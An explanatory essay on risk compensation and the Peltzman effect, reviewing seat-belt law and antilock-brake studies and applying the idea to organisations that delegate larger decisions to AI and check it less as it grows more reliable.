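# Risk compensation and the Peltzman effect as an analogy for trust in AI

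## What risk compensation is, and what it would mean for AI

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk because a safety measure has lowered the danger, or seems to have. The standard example is a driver who gets better brakes, learns that the car stops in a shorter distance, and starts braking later. Gibson and Crooks described this habit in 1938, in a passage that Vrolix (2006) quotes in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. On their account, a driver keeps the same relative margin around the stopping distance, so better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer.

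An organisation could do much the same with an AI system that approves payments. As long as the system makes frequent mistakes, the finance department lets it approve only small invoices and keeps the large ones for staff. As the system improves and makes fewer mistakes, the department lets it approve larger invoices, so each mistake costs more.

Companies already set limits of this kind. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the financial technology company Mercury had launched cards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. By November, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), financial technology companies were building cards that gave agents different degrees of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget. Such limits are easy to raise as agents err less often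 on a given kind of task.

Several terms for these responses overlap. Behavioural adaptation is the broadest and covers any change in behaviour after a safety measure, including changes that make people safer, though Vrolix notes that researchers mostly focus on the harmful ones. The Peltzman effect is risk compensation that reduces the expected benefit of a safety rule. It is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American car safety rules had not lowered the highway death rate. In a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund described the idea these terms share as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions.

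### Some of the gain, or all of it

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that people cancel by changing their behaviour. The weak claim about risk compensation is only that some offset exists, while the strong claim is that the offset is full, so the safety measure achieves nothing in the long run. People often argue against the strong claim as though they were refuting the weak one.

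Peltzman's theory supports only the weak claim. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) gives a clear version of it. Drivers want safety, but they also want what economists call driving intensity, which includes speed, short following distances and chances taken at junctions. An airbag reduces the chance of injury at any given speed. A driver can keep the whole gain as safety, use all of it to drive faster, or split it, and could even end up less safe than before. The theory can't predict which of these will happen, so the response has to be measured. Peltzman takes the same view in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, where he calls his 1975 study "primitive" and says that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute how large the response is in particular cases.

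The strong form of the claim comes from the psychologist Gerald Wilde, who argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk that a population is willing to accept, which he called the target level of risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the mechanism to a thermostat. People compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept. If the road feels safer than their target, they drive faster or travel more, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. The resulting accidents later affect how dangerous the road seems. Opening a window changes the temperature of a heated room for a while, but only a new thermostat setting changes it permanently. On this theory, better brakes and wider lanes bring no lasting reduction in accidents, while rewards for accident-free driving can, because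 they change the target.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Serious accidents fell sharply, but the rate returned to its earlier level within about a year. This is good evidence that drivers respond to perceived danger, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. A driver who merely trades speed against safety would also relax after finding that driving on the right was less dangerous than it had seemed.

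The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans rejected the theory. In the book chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he likened the continuing debate to one about whether the earth is flat. His main evidence was that risk has not stayed constant. American road deaths per unit of distance were over 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. The theory's defenders can reply that it concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, and that people now travel further and faster. Evans answered that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could close gaps of that size, and his argument about hours on the road is the stronger one. The ILO Encyclopaedia says that accidents per head showed no downward trend over the twentieth century, once periods of high unemployment are taken into account. Rates per head are harder to interpret, because they also reflect how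 much people choose to travel, and people travel more for many reasons besides safety.

The choice of denominator matters for AI too. An organisation's expected loss per decision can fall while its yearly loss stays flat, because it hands more decisions to AI. A company that had a fixed annual allowance for payment errors and expanded its use of AI until errors used up the allowance would behave as Wilde says drivers do.

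### Measuring the offset

The size of the offset comes from comparing the improvement that occurred with the improvement that would have occurred had nobody changed their behaviour:

offset = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ reduction expected with unchanged behaviour)

Evans used an equivalent formula, in which the actual change equals (1 + *f*) times the expected change, and the offset is −*f*. An offset of 0% means people got the full expected gain, 100% means they got none of it, and anything above 100% means the measure left them less safe than before. The offset can be negative if a safety measure prompts extra care.

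One experiment Evans reviewed illustrates the measure. In 1976 he and Herman asked drivers waiting at a crossing on private roads to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters let the waiting car accelerate at full power, it gained 0.50 seconds of safety margin. The drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the added margin. The experiment did not measure crashes.

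Suppose the error rate of the AI system that approves payments falls from 2% to 1%, and that an error initially costs $100,000. Expected loss per decision starts at $2,000 and should fall to $1,000. But the organisation responds by letting the system approve larger payments, and the loss per error rises to $150,000. Expected loss then falls only to $1,500, a reduction of $500 instead of the expected $1,000, so the offset is 50%. If the loss per error had risen to $200,000, the offset would have been 100%.

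Suppose the loss per error is proportional to *p* to the power −*e*, where *p* is the error rate and *e* measures how strongly the organisation responds to better reliability. Expected loss is the error rate times the loss per error, so it is proportional to *p* to the power 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the organisation does not respond, and expected loss falls in proportion to the error rate. If *e* is 1, the larger loss per error fully offsets the lower error rate, and expected loss does not change. If *e* is above 1, greater reliability raises expected loss. In the payments example, *e* is about 0.58.

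The same rule appears in the theory of demand. When a price falls, people buy more, but they spend more in total only if their purchases grow by a larger proportion than the price fell. David Henderson makes this comparison, which he calls imperfect, in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* to explain why the Peltzman effect does not imply a full offset. Here the error rate corresponds to the price, and expected loss to total spending.

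The offset can look modest even when the remaining risk is far higher than the engineering improvement alone would have left it. If *e* stays at 0.58 and the error rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, the loss per error rises to about $385,000 and the expected loss falls to about $770. The offset is only 32%, but the expected loss is nearly four times the $200 it would have been if behaviour had not changed.

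The measure also depends on an estimate of the reduction that would have followed if behaviour had stayed the same, which nobody observes. For cars, this estimate usually comes from engineering tests. If the tests overstate a device's benefit, the formula will show an offset even if no driver has changed their behaviour. An AI system's benchmark scores can mislead in the same way.

### Larger stakes and less checking

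A driver can respond to a safer car mainly by driving harder or paying less attention. Similarly, people who use AI can raise the delegated stakes, meaning how much can be lost if a decision or action handed to the system goes wrong. They can also cut their checking effort, the time and attention they spend verifying what it does.

These responses multiply. Suppose that human reviewers originally catch half of the system's errors, and that checking less carefully means they catch only a quarter:

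| | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Loss per missed error | Expected loss per decision | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2% | 50% | $100,000 | $1,000 | – |
| Better system, same behaviour | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | $500 | 0% |
| Larger payments | 1% | 50% | $150,000 | $750 | 50% |
| Less checking | 1% | 75% | $100,000 | $750 | 50% |
| Larger payments and less checking | 1% | 75% | $150,000 | $1,125 | 125% |

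Either response alone removes half of the organisation's safety gain, and both together leave it worse off than with the less reliable system. A study that measures only one response can therefore miss a full offset.

People may check AI less as it becomes more reliable. When the error rate halves, the same check prevents half as much loss, and the reviewer spends nearly all day looking at correct work. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that as AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed to keep people checking it consistently rises sharply. In medicine, the Society for Risk Analysis's *New Research Identifies "Agentic Loafing"* (2026) announced a study that coined that term for clinicians who stop using AI as a tool and just approve its judgments. The study attributes this to institutional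 pressures, including a performance culture that pushes clinicians to delegate. Those pressures could exist even if the AI had not improved.

Larger stakes should lead to more checking, since a check on a bigger payment prevents a bigger loss. An organisation that raises the stakes and cuts checking at the same time may have a good reason, such as the cost of reviewers, or it may have stopped paying attention.

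People may also delegate more to AI for reasons other than risk compensation. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, points out that AI agents are effective and currently cheap, which can encourage people to delegate tasks that were not worth doing. An organisation that delegates more because AI became cheaper, or because its competitors were delegating more, has taken on more risk for reasons that have little to do with safety.

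### When the extra risk is worth taking

An offset can be a reasonable choice. A driver who speeds up after getting an airbag arrives sooner. Henderson recalls arguing, at the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, that this counts as a benefit. In the first payments example, the organisation accepts $500 more expected loss per decision than it had to. If handing the larger payments to the AI saves $600 of staff time on each, the organisation gains a net $100 per payment.

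The people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. Suppose clerks get 3% of the $150,000 payments wrong. Their expected loss is $4,500 per payment, compared with $1,500 for the AI system. Moving those payments to the system raises the system's average loss but lowers the organisation's. An offset calculated from the AI system's record alone would not show the reduction in the organisation's loss.

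Counting accidents can mislead for a similar reason. Peltzman argued that the 1966 American car rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so the number of drivers killed didn't change. With the payments, there are fewer errors but each does more damage. Total harm depends on both frequency and severity, and judging whether people are better off also means counting what they gained by taking the risk.

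The argument that the extra risk is worthwhile fails when somebody else bears it. A driver who goes faster arrives sooner but also endangers pedestrians, and a company that uses AI may save on staff while its customers suffer from the errors.

It also fails when people misjudge the risk. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, model people who judge very low and very high risks fairly well but underestimate those in between. In a safer environment, such people can end up in the middle range, where they run more risk than they intended. In some cases, the model implies that making the environment less safe would leave them better off. Painted pedestrian crossings may be a real example of misplaced confidence. Evans describes a five-year study in which Herms compared 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars struck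 about twice as many pedestrians at the marked ones. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. The figures fit that explanation, but they do not show what the pedestrians were thinking.

For AI, the corresponding ideal is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches a system's actual reliability on the task at hand. That reliability can vary between similar tasks. A system that errs on 1% of routine $100,000 invoices might err on 2% of unusual $150,000 ones. The organisation would lose an average of $3,000 on each of the larger payments, more than it lost on the smaller ones before the system improved, and its records on the routine invoices would not show the higher error rate.

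It is not yet settled whether organisations delegate higher-stakes work to AI systems, or check it less, because the systems have become more reliable. If they do, it is also unclear how much of the safety gain this offsets. Evidence that users take more risk answers only part of the question. Measuring the offset also requires data on losses and a credible estimate of what they would have been if nobody had changed their behaviour. Road safety researchers have argued over this kind of estimate since Peltzman's study appeared.

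## Car safety rules and seat-belt laws in the United States

In the mid to late 1960s, the US federal government began to require safety equipment in new cars. According to Econlib, cars had to have a belt for every occupant, padded dashboards, dual brakes, windscreens that were harder to break through and steering columns that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Most of this equipment protects people during a crash. For example, the Transportation Research Board explains that the standard for steering columns requires them to yield forward and cushion the driver's chest. Only the dual brakes, which keep some stopping power if one circuit fails, help to prevent crashes.

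These rules required cars to have belts but did not require people to wear them. States began requiring that later, starting with New York in December 1984. Economists have looked for risk compensation after both kinds of rule, and the laws on wearing belts give much better evidence because states adopted them in different years. Researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet. The equipment rules applied to the whole country, so Peltzman had little to compare the United States with except a forecast.

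### Peltzman's forecast

Engineering studies of the time implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, so the equipment should have reduced deaths by about 17% (from 120 to 100, for example). In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman examined whether it had.

Peltzman expected drivers to trade some of their added protection for driving intensity. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lester Lave and W. E. Weber with first proposing the idea in 1970 and Peltzman with thinking it through more fully. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, says that in Peltzman's version drivers want to save time so they can earn more money.

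Peltzman then estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation to data from 1947 to 1965, before the rules could have had much effect, relating the yearly death rate to the cost of accidents, income, alcohol consumption, driving speed, the proportion of young people and a general trend. He entered the values of those variables for 1966 to 1972 to predict the death rate for each year. If the rules had saved lives overall, the actual death rate should have dropped below the prediction.

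Total deaths did not fall below the number the equation predicted, and Peltzman concluded that the offset was virtually complete. But fewer car occupants died than predicted, while more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. According to Econlib, motorcyclist deaths also rose. This pattern is better evidence of risk compensation than the unchanged total, because if the equipment hadn't worked, we would expect both occupant and pedestrian deaths to match the forecast.

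### Why deaths outside the car matter

A car occupant's risk of dying has two parts:

risk of death = chance of a crash × chance of dying in that crash

Seat belts lower the chance of dying in a crash, and riskier driving raises the chance of having one. Occupant deaths depend on both, so if they fall less than expected, drivers may have become more reckless or belts may protect people less well than engineers thought.

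Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists help to separate these explanations. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect them, so belts can affect how many of them die only by changing how people drive. Cohen and Einav (2003) use this reasoning to test for compensation in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. A rise in non-occupant deaths as belt use increases would support the theory, while no change or a fall would count against it.

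Risk compensation could be morally harmful without changing the total number of deaths, by shifting deaths from people who chose the risk to people who did not.

The test can miss some compensation. Drivers who speed up on motorways, where nobody walks, endanger mainly themselves and people in other cars, and those deaths all count as occupant deaths. The test can also suggest compensation where there is none, since pedestrian deaths depend on how much people walk and cycle, and Cohen and Einav had no state data on that. Under the 1960s rules, better brakes should have saved some pedestrians, so a rise in pedestrian deaths would, if anything, understate how much drivers had changed.

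### What the critics found wrong

Peltzman's result is the difference between actual deaths and a forecast of deaths without the rules, so it can be no more reliable than the forecast. The required equipment was expected to prevent 20 of every 120 deaths. If the equation predicted 100 deaths when the true figure without the rules would have been 120, the equipment could have prevented all 20 and still appeared to have saved nobody.

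In Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with Peltzman's reply, the statistician H. C. Joksch reconstructed the equations behind Peltzman's forecast and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He judged some of the variables arbitrary and others correlated with each other, and he thought Peltzman had left out important factors. He also found that Peltzman's comparison of states disagreed with the forecast about the influence of important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents. Joksch built a mock trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models can mislead.

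Robertson objected to the data as well as the method. Peltzman had used death rates that combined different types of road users, and questionable proxies for some variables. Motorcycling was growing quickly in the 1960s, so deaths among people outside cars could rise even if car drivers behaved no differently. When Robertson accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the distorting proxies, the same kind of model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrian deaths.

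In 1981 he returned to the question with an analysis that accounted for vehicles' type, age and applicable safety rules. Occupants of regulated cars died less often per mile, and the cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. He estimated that the rules saved about 37,000 lives in total from 1975 to 1978. The pedestrian result is harder to reconcile with Peltzman's theory than a failed forecast, because the theory predicts that better-protected cars will hit more pedestrians. However, drivers of newer and older cars differ, and adjusting for a car's age only partly corrects for that.

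Other economists kept Peltzman's theory but got different estimates. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, also used national figures over time and found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Within ten years, estimates of the offset ranged from virtually complete to nearly zero, even though the studies covered the same country and Garbacz used Peltzman's basic model. National totals provide only one observation a year, and many things besides car design changed over those years.

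In *Buckle Up or Slow Down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) drew on the psychology of judgement as well as economics and examined assumptions earlier studies had taken for granted, but they still could not estimate the offset precisely. An imprecise estimate gives little support to either side, because it may be compatible with both a small response and a large one.

Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used reports on individual accidents instead of national totals and found support for risk compensation. His estimates imply that drivers become both more aggressive and less attentive as driving gets safer. The inattention matters because drivers can become less attentive without deciding to trade safety for time. But accident reports cover only people who had accidents, so they provide little information about drivers who became more careful and avoided one.

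### What Peltzman did and did not claim

In his article, Peltzman called the offset virtually complete. He was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a study published that December by the American Enterprise Institute, a policy research organisation. There he described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" and accepted that regulation had probably made accidents less costly than the market alone would have done. His theory assumes that the equipment protects drivers in a crash, since they would otherwise have no reason to respond to it.

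In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman called the study "primitive" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in as a term paper now, he would ask her to redo it. He also called it "ridiculous" to treat him as an opponent of seat belts, and he advises people to wear them. He still defends the claim that any regulation will provoke some offsetting behaviour, because it restricts what people can do without removing their reasons for wanting to do it.

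Peltzman's interview and his 1975 article differ on who bears the risk. In the interview, he says just as many drivers die as before, because they drive less carefully and cancel out their added protection. In the article, drivers keep some of that protection, but their riskier driving harms other people.

### Laws that made people wear belts

By the end of 1995, every state except New Hampshire had a law requiring adults to wear seat belts. Under a primary law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while under a secondary law they can issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else.

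Cohen and Einav collected data for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Unlike most earlier researchers, they had figures on how many people wore belts, mainly from counts by observers at junctions. They could therefore estimate separately how much the laws raised belt use and how the extra belt use affected deaths. Secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22.

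Cohen and Einav found no sign that higher belt use led to more deaths outside the car. In a simple comparison, states and years with more belt use did have more non-occupant deaths, and earlier studies had taken similar correlations as support for Peltzman. But people have more reason to wear belts where roads are dangerous, and more pedestrians die on those roads too, so the correlation can appear without any compensation. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, the correlation disappeared in one version of their model and reversed in the other.

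Even this comparison could mislead, because a state where deaths are rising might run a campaign to promote belts, and belt use and deaths would then rise together. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, a method called instrumental variables. It works if the timing of the laws was unrelated to trends in deaths. They argued that crowded legislative calendars and disputes over individual rights had largely determined the timing, and they found no sign that deaths had been rising or falling before the laws.

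With this method, belts clearly saved car occupants, with each extra percentage point of belt use saving about 136 lives a year nationally. The effect on non-occupant deaths was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its sign depended on whether the model used absolute or percentage terms for deaths. Cohen and Einav found no strong support for the Peltzman effect. They reached the same conclusion when they looked only at pedestrians and when they used a smaller dataset of accident counts from 17 states.

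One exception was a statistically significant rise of about 9% in non-occupant deaths associated with primary laws, which appeared when they related deaths directly to the laws and measured the change as a percentage. The rise disappeared when they measured the change in absolute terms. They acknowledged that some kind of Peltzman effect could explain it, but thought this was the wrong interpretation because belt use itself showed no such relationship, and they offered no other explanation.

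### Adding data up to 2019

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and then added 22 years of data, during which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws.

Anderson and colleagues also addressed a statistical problem that economists had only recently recognised. The older method sometimes compares states that are just adopting a law with states that already have one. If a law's benefit keeps growing for several years, the early adopters are still improving, so the newer law looks less effective than it is. Anderson and colleagues added a newer method that compares each group of adopting states only with states that never adopted that type of law.

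Starting with a primary seat-belt law reduced a state's occupant deaths per mile by 5 to 9%. The timing of the drop makes this convincing. In a version of the analysis that counted every primary law, including upgrades from secondary laws, occupant deaths followed the same trend as in other states before the law, fell by about 5% in the year it took effect, and were down nearly 9% after four or more years. If drivers had gradually taken more risks as they got used to belts, the benefit should have shrunk. Rising belt use could have hidden some shrinkage, but not enough riskier driving to cancel the whole benefit.

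Secondary laws had a smaller effect. The older method gives a reduction of about 4% over the longer period, while the newer one gives an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Anderson and colleagues report no evidence of a relationship for people outside the car in their main results. The estimates look less settled when the absolute and percentage versions are compared. The table shows their results, converted to approximate percentages, for states that began with a primary law.

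| Method and years | Measure | Occupant deaths | Non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, 1983–1997 | Absolute | −5% | −2% |
| Older method, 1983–2019 | Absolute | −9% | −4% |
| Newer method, 1983–2019 | Absolute | −7% | −7% |
| Older method, 1983–1997 | Percentage | −5% | +10% |
| Older method, 1983–2019 | Percentage | −7% | +8% |
| Newer method, 1983–2019 | Percentage | −6% | +7% |

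Every occupant estimate in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the non-occupant estimates is. The sign of the non-occupant estimates also depends on whether changes in deaths are measured in absolute or percentage terms. States with many pedestrian deaths per mile have more influence on the absolute estimates. The percentage estimates are noisier because a small change in deaths can be a large percentage change in a state with few of them. Only eight states began with a primary law, so a few unusual ones could affect either set of estimates.

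The absence of a significant rise is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. For the absolute measure over the full period, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 13%. Anderson and colleagues got more precise estimates when they counted all primary laws together: a fall of around 7%, with upper limits between roughly no change and a 7% rise. These estimates are evidence against a large rise, but not a small one.

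### Did the upgrades harm people outside the car?

The clearest hint of compensation comes from states that moved from a secondary to a primary seat-belt law. Anderson and colleagues count each state equally in their main results, but they also ran four analyses that weight states by population. In three of those four, non-occupant deaths rose by a statistically significant amount after the change in law, which they describe as consistent with risk compensation.

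The rise was about 14% in the data up to 1997, but that estimate depends on very few states. Only six upgraded their belt laws in that period, three of them in the last three months of 1997. Until then, the evidence came from California, Louisiana and Georgia, and California has by far the most people. Anything else that made Californian streets more dangerous for pedestrians after 1993 would look like an effect of the belt law.

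The two methods disagree on the longer data, which include many more upgrades. The older method estimates that deaths outside the car rose by about 3%, which is not statistically significant, while the newer one estimates a statistically significant rise of about 9%. In the newer estimate, this rise offsets about three-quarters of the fall in deaths inside the car, but that fall is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures justify more research on upgrades but are too uncertain to support a claim that upgrades shifted deaths from drivers to pedestrians.

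Even if the percentage estimates for the first primary laws are right, those laws saved many more people than they harmed. Cohen and Einav's percentage estimates are a 6% fall in occupant deaths and a 9% rise in non-occupant deaths, and their data contain roughly 35,000 and 5,000 of these deaths a year. Applied to the whole country, the estimates would mean about 2,100 fewer deaths inside cars and 440 more outside them. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, but the added deaths would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved.

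### How much of the expected saving arrived

In May 2026, Maheshri and Winston argued in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that much of the research on seat belts overstates their benefit because it ignores how drivers respond. They contrast crash tests and studies of actual crashes, which mostly suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, with studies of state laws, which find reductions of 4 to 9%.

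Their criticism of crash data is sound, because police reports describe only people who crashed. Researchers can use the reports to compare how belted and unbelted people fare in a crash, but not to find out whether wearing a belt makes a crash more likely. In 1986, Leonard Evans compared belted and unbelted people in the same car and found that belts cut the risk of death by 42%. Because both people were in the same crash, that figure leaves out any effect of belts on the number of crashes.

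The gap between 40 to 60% and 4 to 9% is much less informative, because the figures measure different things. The higher figures measure the effect of wearing a belt on one person in a crash, while the lower ones measure the effect across a whole state when a law leads some extra people to buckle up. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies measure different quantities, but say that differences in context cannot explain the contrast. A rough calculation suggests that most of the gap disappears once the quantities match.

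About 30% of people wore belts in states without a law, and a primary law raised that to about 52%. Suppose a belt prevents 45% of deaths in crashes, and that neither the number of crashes nor the kind of people who have them changes. Relative to a state where nobody wears a belt:

- deaths before the law: 1 − (0.45 × 0.30) = 0.865
- deaths after the law: 1 − (0.45 × 0.52) = 0.766

The expected fall was about 11% and the observed fall was 5 to 9%, so the shortfall is between roughly 20 and 50% of the expected gain. That is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the gap between 45% and 5%.

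Cohen and Einav found a similar shortfall using a different method. The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 5,536 deaths a year, while Cohen and Einav expected it to prevent 1,500 to 3,000.

Even if people had kept driving the same way, seat-belt laws could have saved fewer lives than predicted. Cohen and Einav cite research showing that cautious people are more likely to comply than careless drivers, so the laws have less effect on those most likely to crash. They attribute their disagreement with the government to this kind of difference, because the government's estimate relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, while theirs relied on belt use among drivers on the road.

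Deaths outside the car should show which explanation is right. If riskier driving caused the whole shortfall, crashes would have to rise by about 3 to 7%, and non-occupant deaths should rise by roughly as much. Selection in who chose to buckle up should leave non-occupant deaths unchanged. A rise of 3 to 7% is too small to detect in most of the state data. The percentage estimates of 7 to 10% would be enough to explain the shortfall, but the absolute estimates are evidence against riskier driving. The 20 to 50% figure is best read as a rough upper range for the offset among occupants, because selection probably accounts for part of it.

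Maheshri and Winston also point out that belt use in the United States rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, a relative increase of about 30%, yet road deaths fell by only 2%. They take this as support for the smaller estimates, while noting that the comparison does not hold other influences constant. It is weak evidence because too much else changed over that period, including an increase in the miles Americans drove and the spread of smartphones.

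### Watching drivers put on belts

State data can't show how an individual driver behaves after buckling up, so some researchers have watched drivers directly. In *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation* (1988), Streff and Geller had 56 people drive a go-kart around an oval track. Some started with a seat belt and some without, and half of the drivers switched halfway through.

Among people driving go-karts on an empty track, those with belts went no faster than those without them. A difference appeared only among drivers who had tried both. Those who began without a belt and then put one on increased their speed more than those who had worn one throughout. People may respond to a change in protection that they can feel, and not to protection they have always had. If so, compensation would be more likely just after a belt law than among people who grew up wearing belts. However, speeding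 up on the track carried less risk than it would on a road, because there were no pedestrians, passengers or police.

Janssen tested the idea on Dutch roads in *Seat-Belt Wearing and Driving Behavior* (1994), using a car fitted with instruments. People who did not normally wear belts, the group a seat-belt law is meant to change, drove faster when belted. Janssen then followed new belt wearers for a year and again found signs of higher speeds and closer following. This is better evidence than the go-kart experiment because the drivers were in real traffic and had time to get used to the belts. But they knew they were in a study, and Janssen measured their driving behavior rather than their crash rates.

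Lund and Zador found a different result when they studied a real law in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* (1984). They observed traffic in Newfoundland before and after the Canadian province required belts, and used Nova Scotia for comparison. Without the drivers' knowledge, they recorded speeds, following distances, turns across oncoming traffic and responses to traffic lights. Belt use rose sharply, but drivers took no more risks than before. However, the measurements covered everyone on the road, including people who already wore belts, so the average could have hidden a modest change among reluctant new wearers.

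These findings are compatible if compensation occurs mainly among people who would rather not wear a belt. Such people probably already drive less carefully, so even a small increase in their speed could endanger pedestrians. The effect on pedestrian deaths would still be hard to detect in a state's annual figures.

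## Antilock brakes

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks used better brakes as their example of risk compensation. Antilock brakes, which became common in the early 1990s, let researchers test the idea on real roads. Unlike seat belts, which help only once a crash has begun, antilock brakes help drivers avoid the crash, and a driver who trusts them can use up the benefit directly by following more closely or taking a wet bend faster.

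In an emergency, drivers often press the brake pedal so hard that the wheels stop turning. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead whichever way the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock system senses that a wheel is about to lock, releases the brake on that wheel and applies it again, many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing firmly, and can steer while braking.

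Antilock brakes worked very well on the test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes stopping tests that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran between 1988 and 1991. In 494 straight-line emergency stops with the system on, no car swung sideways. With it off, cars swung sideways in 72 of 88 stops on wet road sealant. The system shortened stopping distances by 5% on dry concrete and by 14% on wet concrete or asphalt. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, because locked wheels push up a bank of gravel that helps to stop the car.

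According to Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, a German analysis of past crashes predicted that antilock brakes on every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. However, NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew how hard to press the pedal.

### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. Wilde's theory predicted no lasting reduction in accidents. Evans reports that the two groups did not differ in overall crash rate. But they had different kinds of crashes, and those the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent. The offset was therefore about 100% when measured in crashes, but smaller when measured in harm.

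Because of random assignment, especially careful or careless drivers could not have chosen the antilock cars. Taxi drivers also brake all day, so they had more chance than most people to learn how the system behaves. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes, and identified six ways drivers compensated. These included paying less attention because they felt safer, and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. The researchers made these observations more than a year after the accident records ended, so the findings show how drivers could have offset the benefit of antilock brakes, but not that these habits caused the earlier crashes.

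*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) tested the hypothesis that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that reduce injuries. Researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport in Oslo and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front at a significantly shorter time headway, the gap measured in seconds. They did not go faster, but dense traffic may have kept all the drivers from going as fast as they wanted. Airbags had no comparable effect, so the headway results supported the hypothesis.

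Drivers with antilock brakes also changed lanes and wore seat belts less often, but differences between the drivers or their cars might explain both findings. Such differences might also explain the headways, because the taxis were not assigned at random. The researchers adjusted for the background information they had collected, but this could not account for everything that affects how closely a driver follows.

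Following more closely need not be more dangerous if the car stops sooner, but on a dry road antilock brakes shorten the braking distance only enough to allow a slightly smaller gap. At 80 km/h, a car needs roughly 30 metres to brake to a stop, so a 5% reduction is about 1.5 metres, which the car covers in less than a tenth of a second. A driver who closed the gap by more than 1.5 metres would have less margin than before.

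### The American crash record

*Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars* (Kahane, 1994) compared various cars' first two model years with antilock brakes to their last two without them. To allow for differences in how much people drove the cars, Kahane compared crashes that the brakes might affect with collisions between vehicles on dry roads, which the brakes seemed to affect very little.

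The cars without antilock brakes had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes, in which a car overturns or hits something like a tree, and 1,021 of the dry-road collisions. The cars with antilock brakes had 463 and 858. The ratio of run-off-road crashes to dry-road collisions was therefore 0.42 without antilock brakes and 0.54 with them, an increase of 28%. The same calculation gives a 24% fall in fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads. These changes roughly cancelled out, so there was almost no net effect on fatal crashes.

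This method could hide some compensation. If people with antilock brakes drove more aggressively everywhere, they would also have more collisions on dry roads, and the ratios would change less. Kahane and Dang reduced this problem by comparing against crashes in which the driver was mostly not at fault, such as when another car hit the driver's stationary car. They also adjusted for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time as antilock brakes. They used data from 1995 to 2007. The table shows the results for cars.

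| Type of crash | Fatal crashes, 1989–1993 | Fatal crashes, 1995–2007 | All reported crashes, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads | −24% | −12% | −37% |
| Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals | −27% | −13% | +8% |
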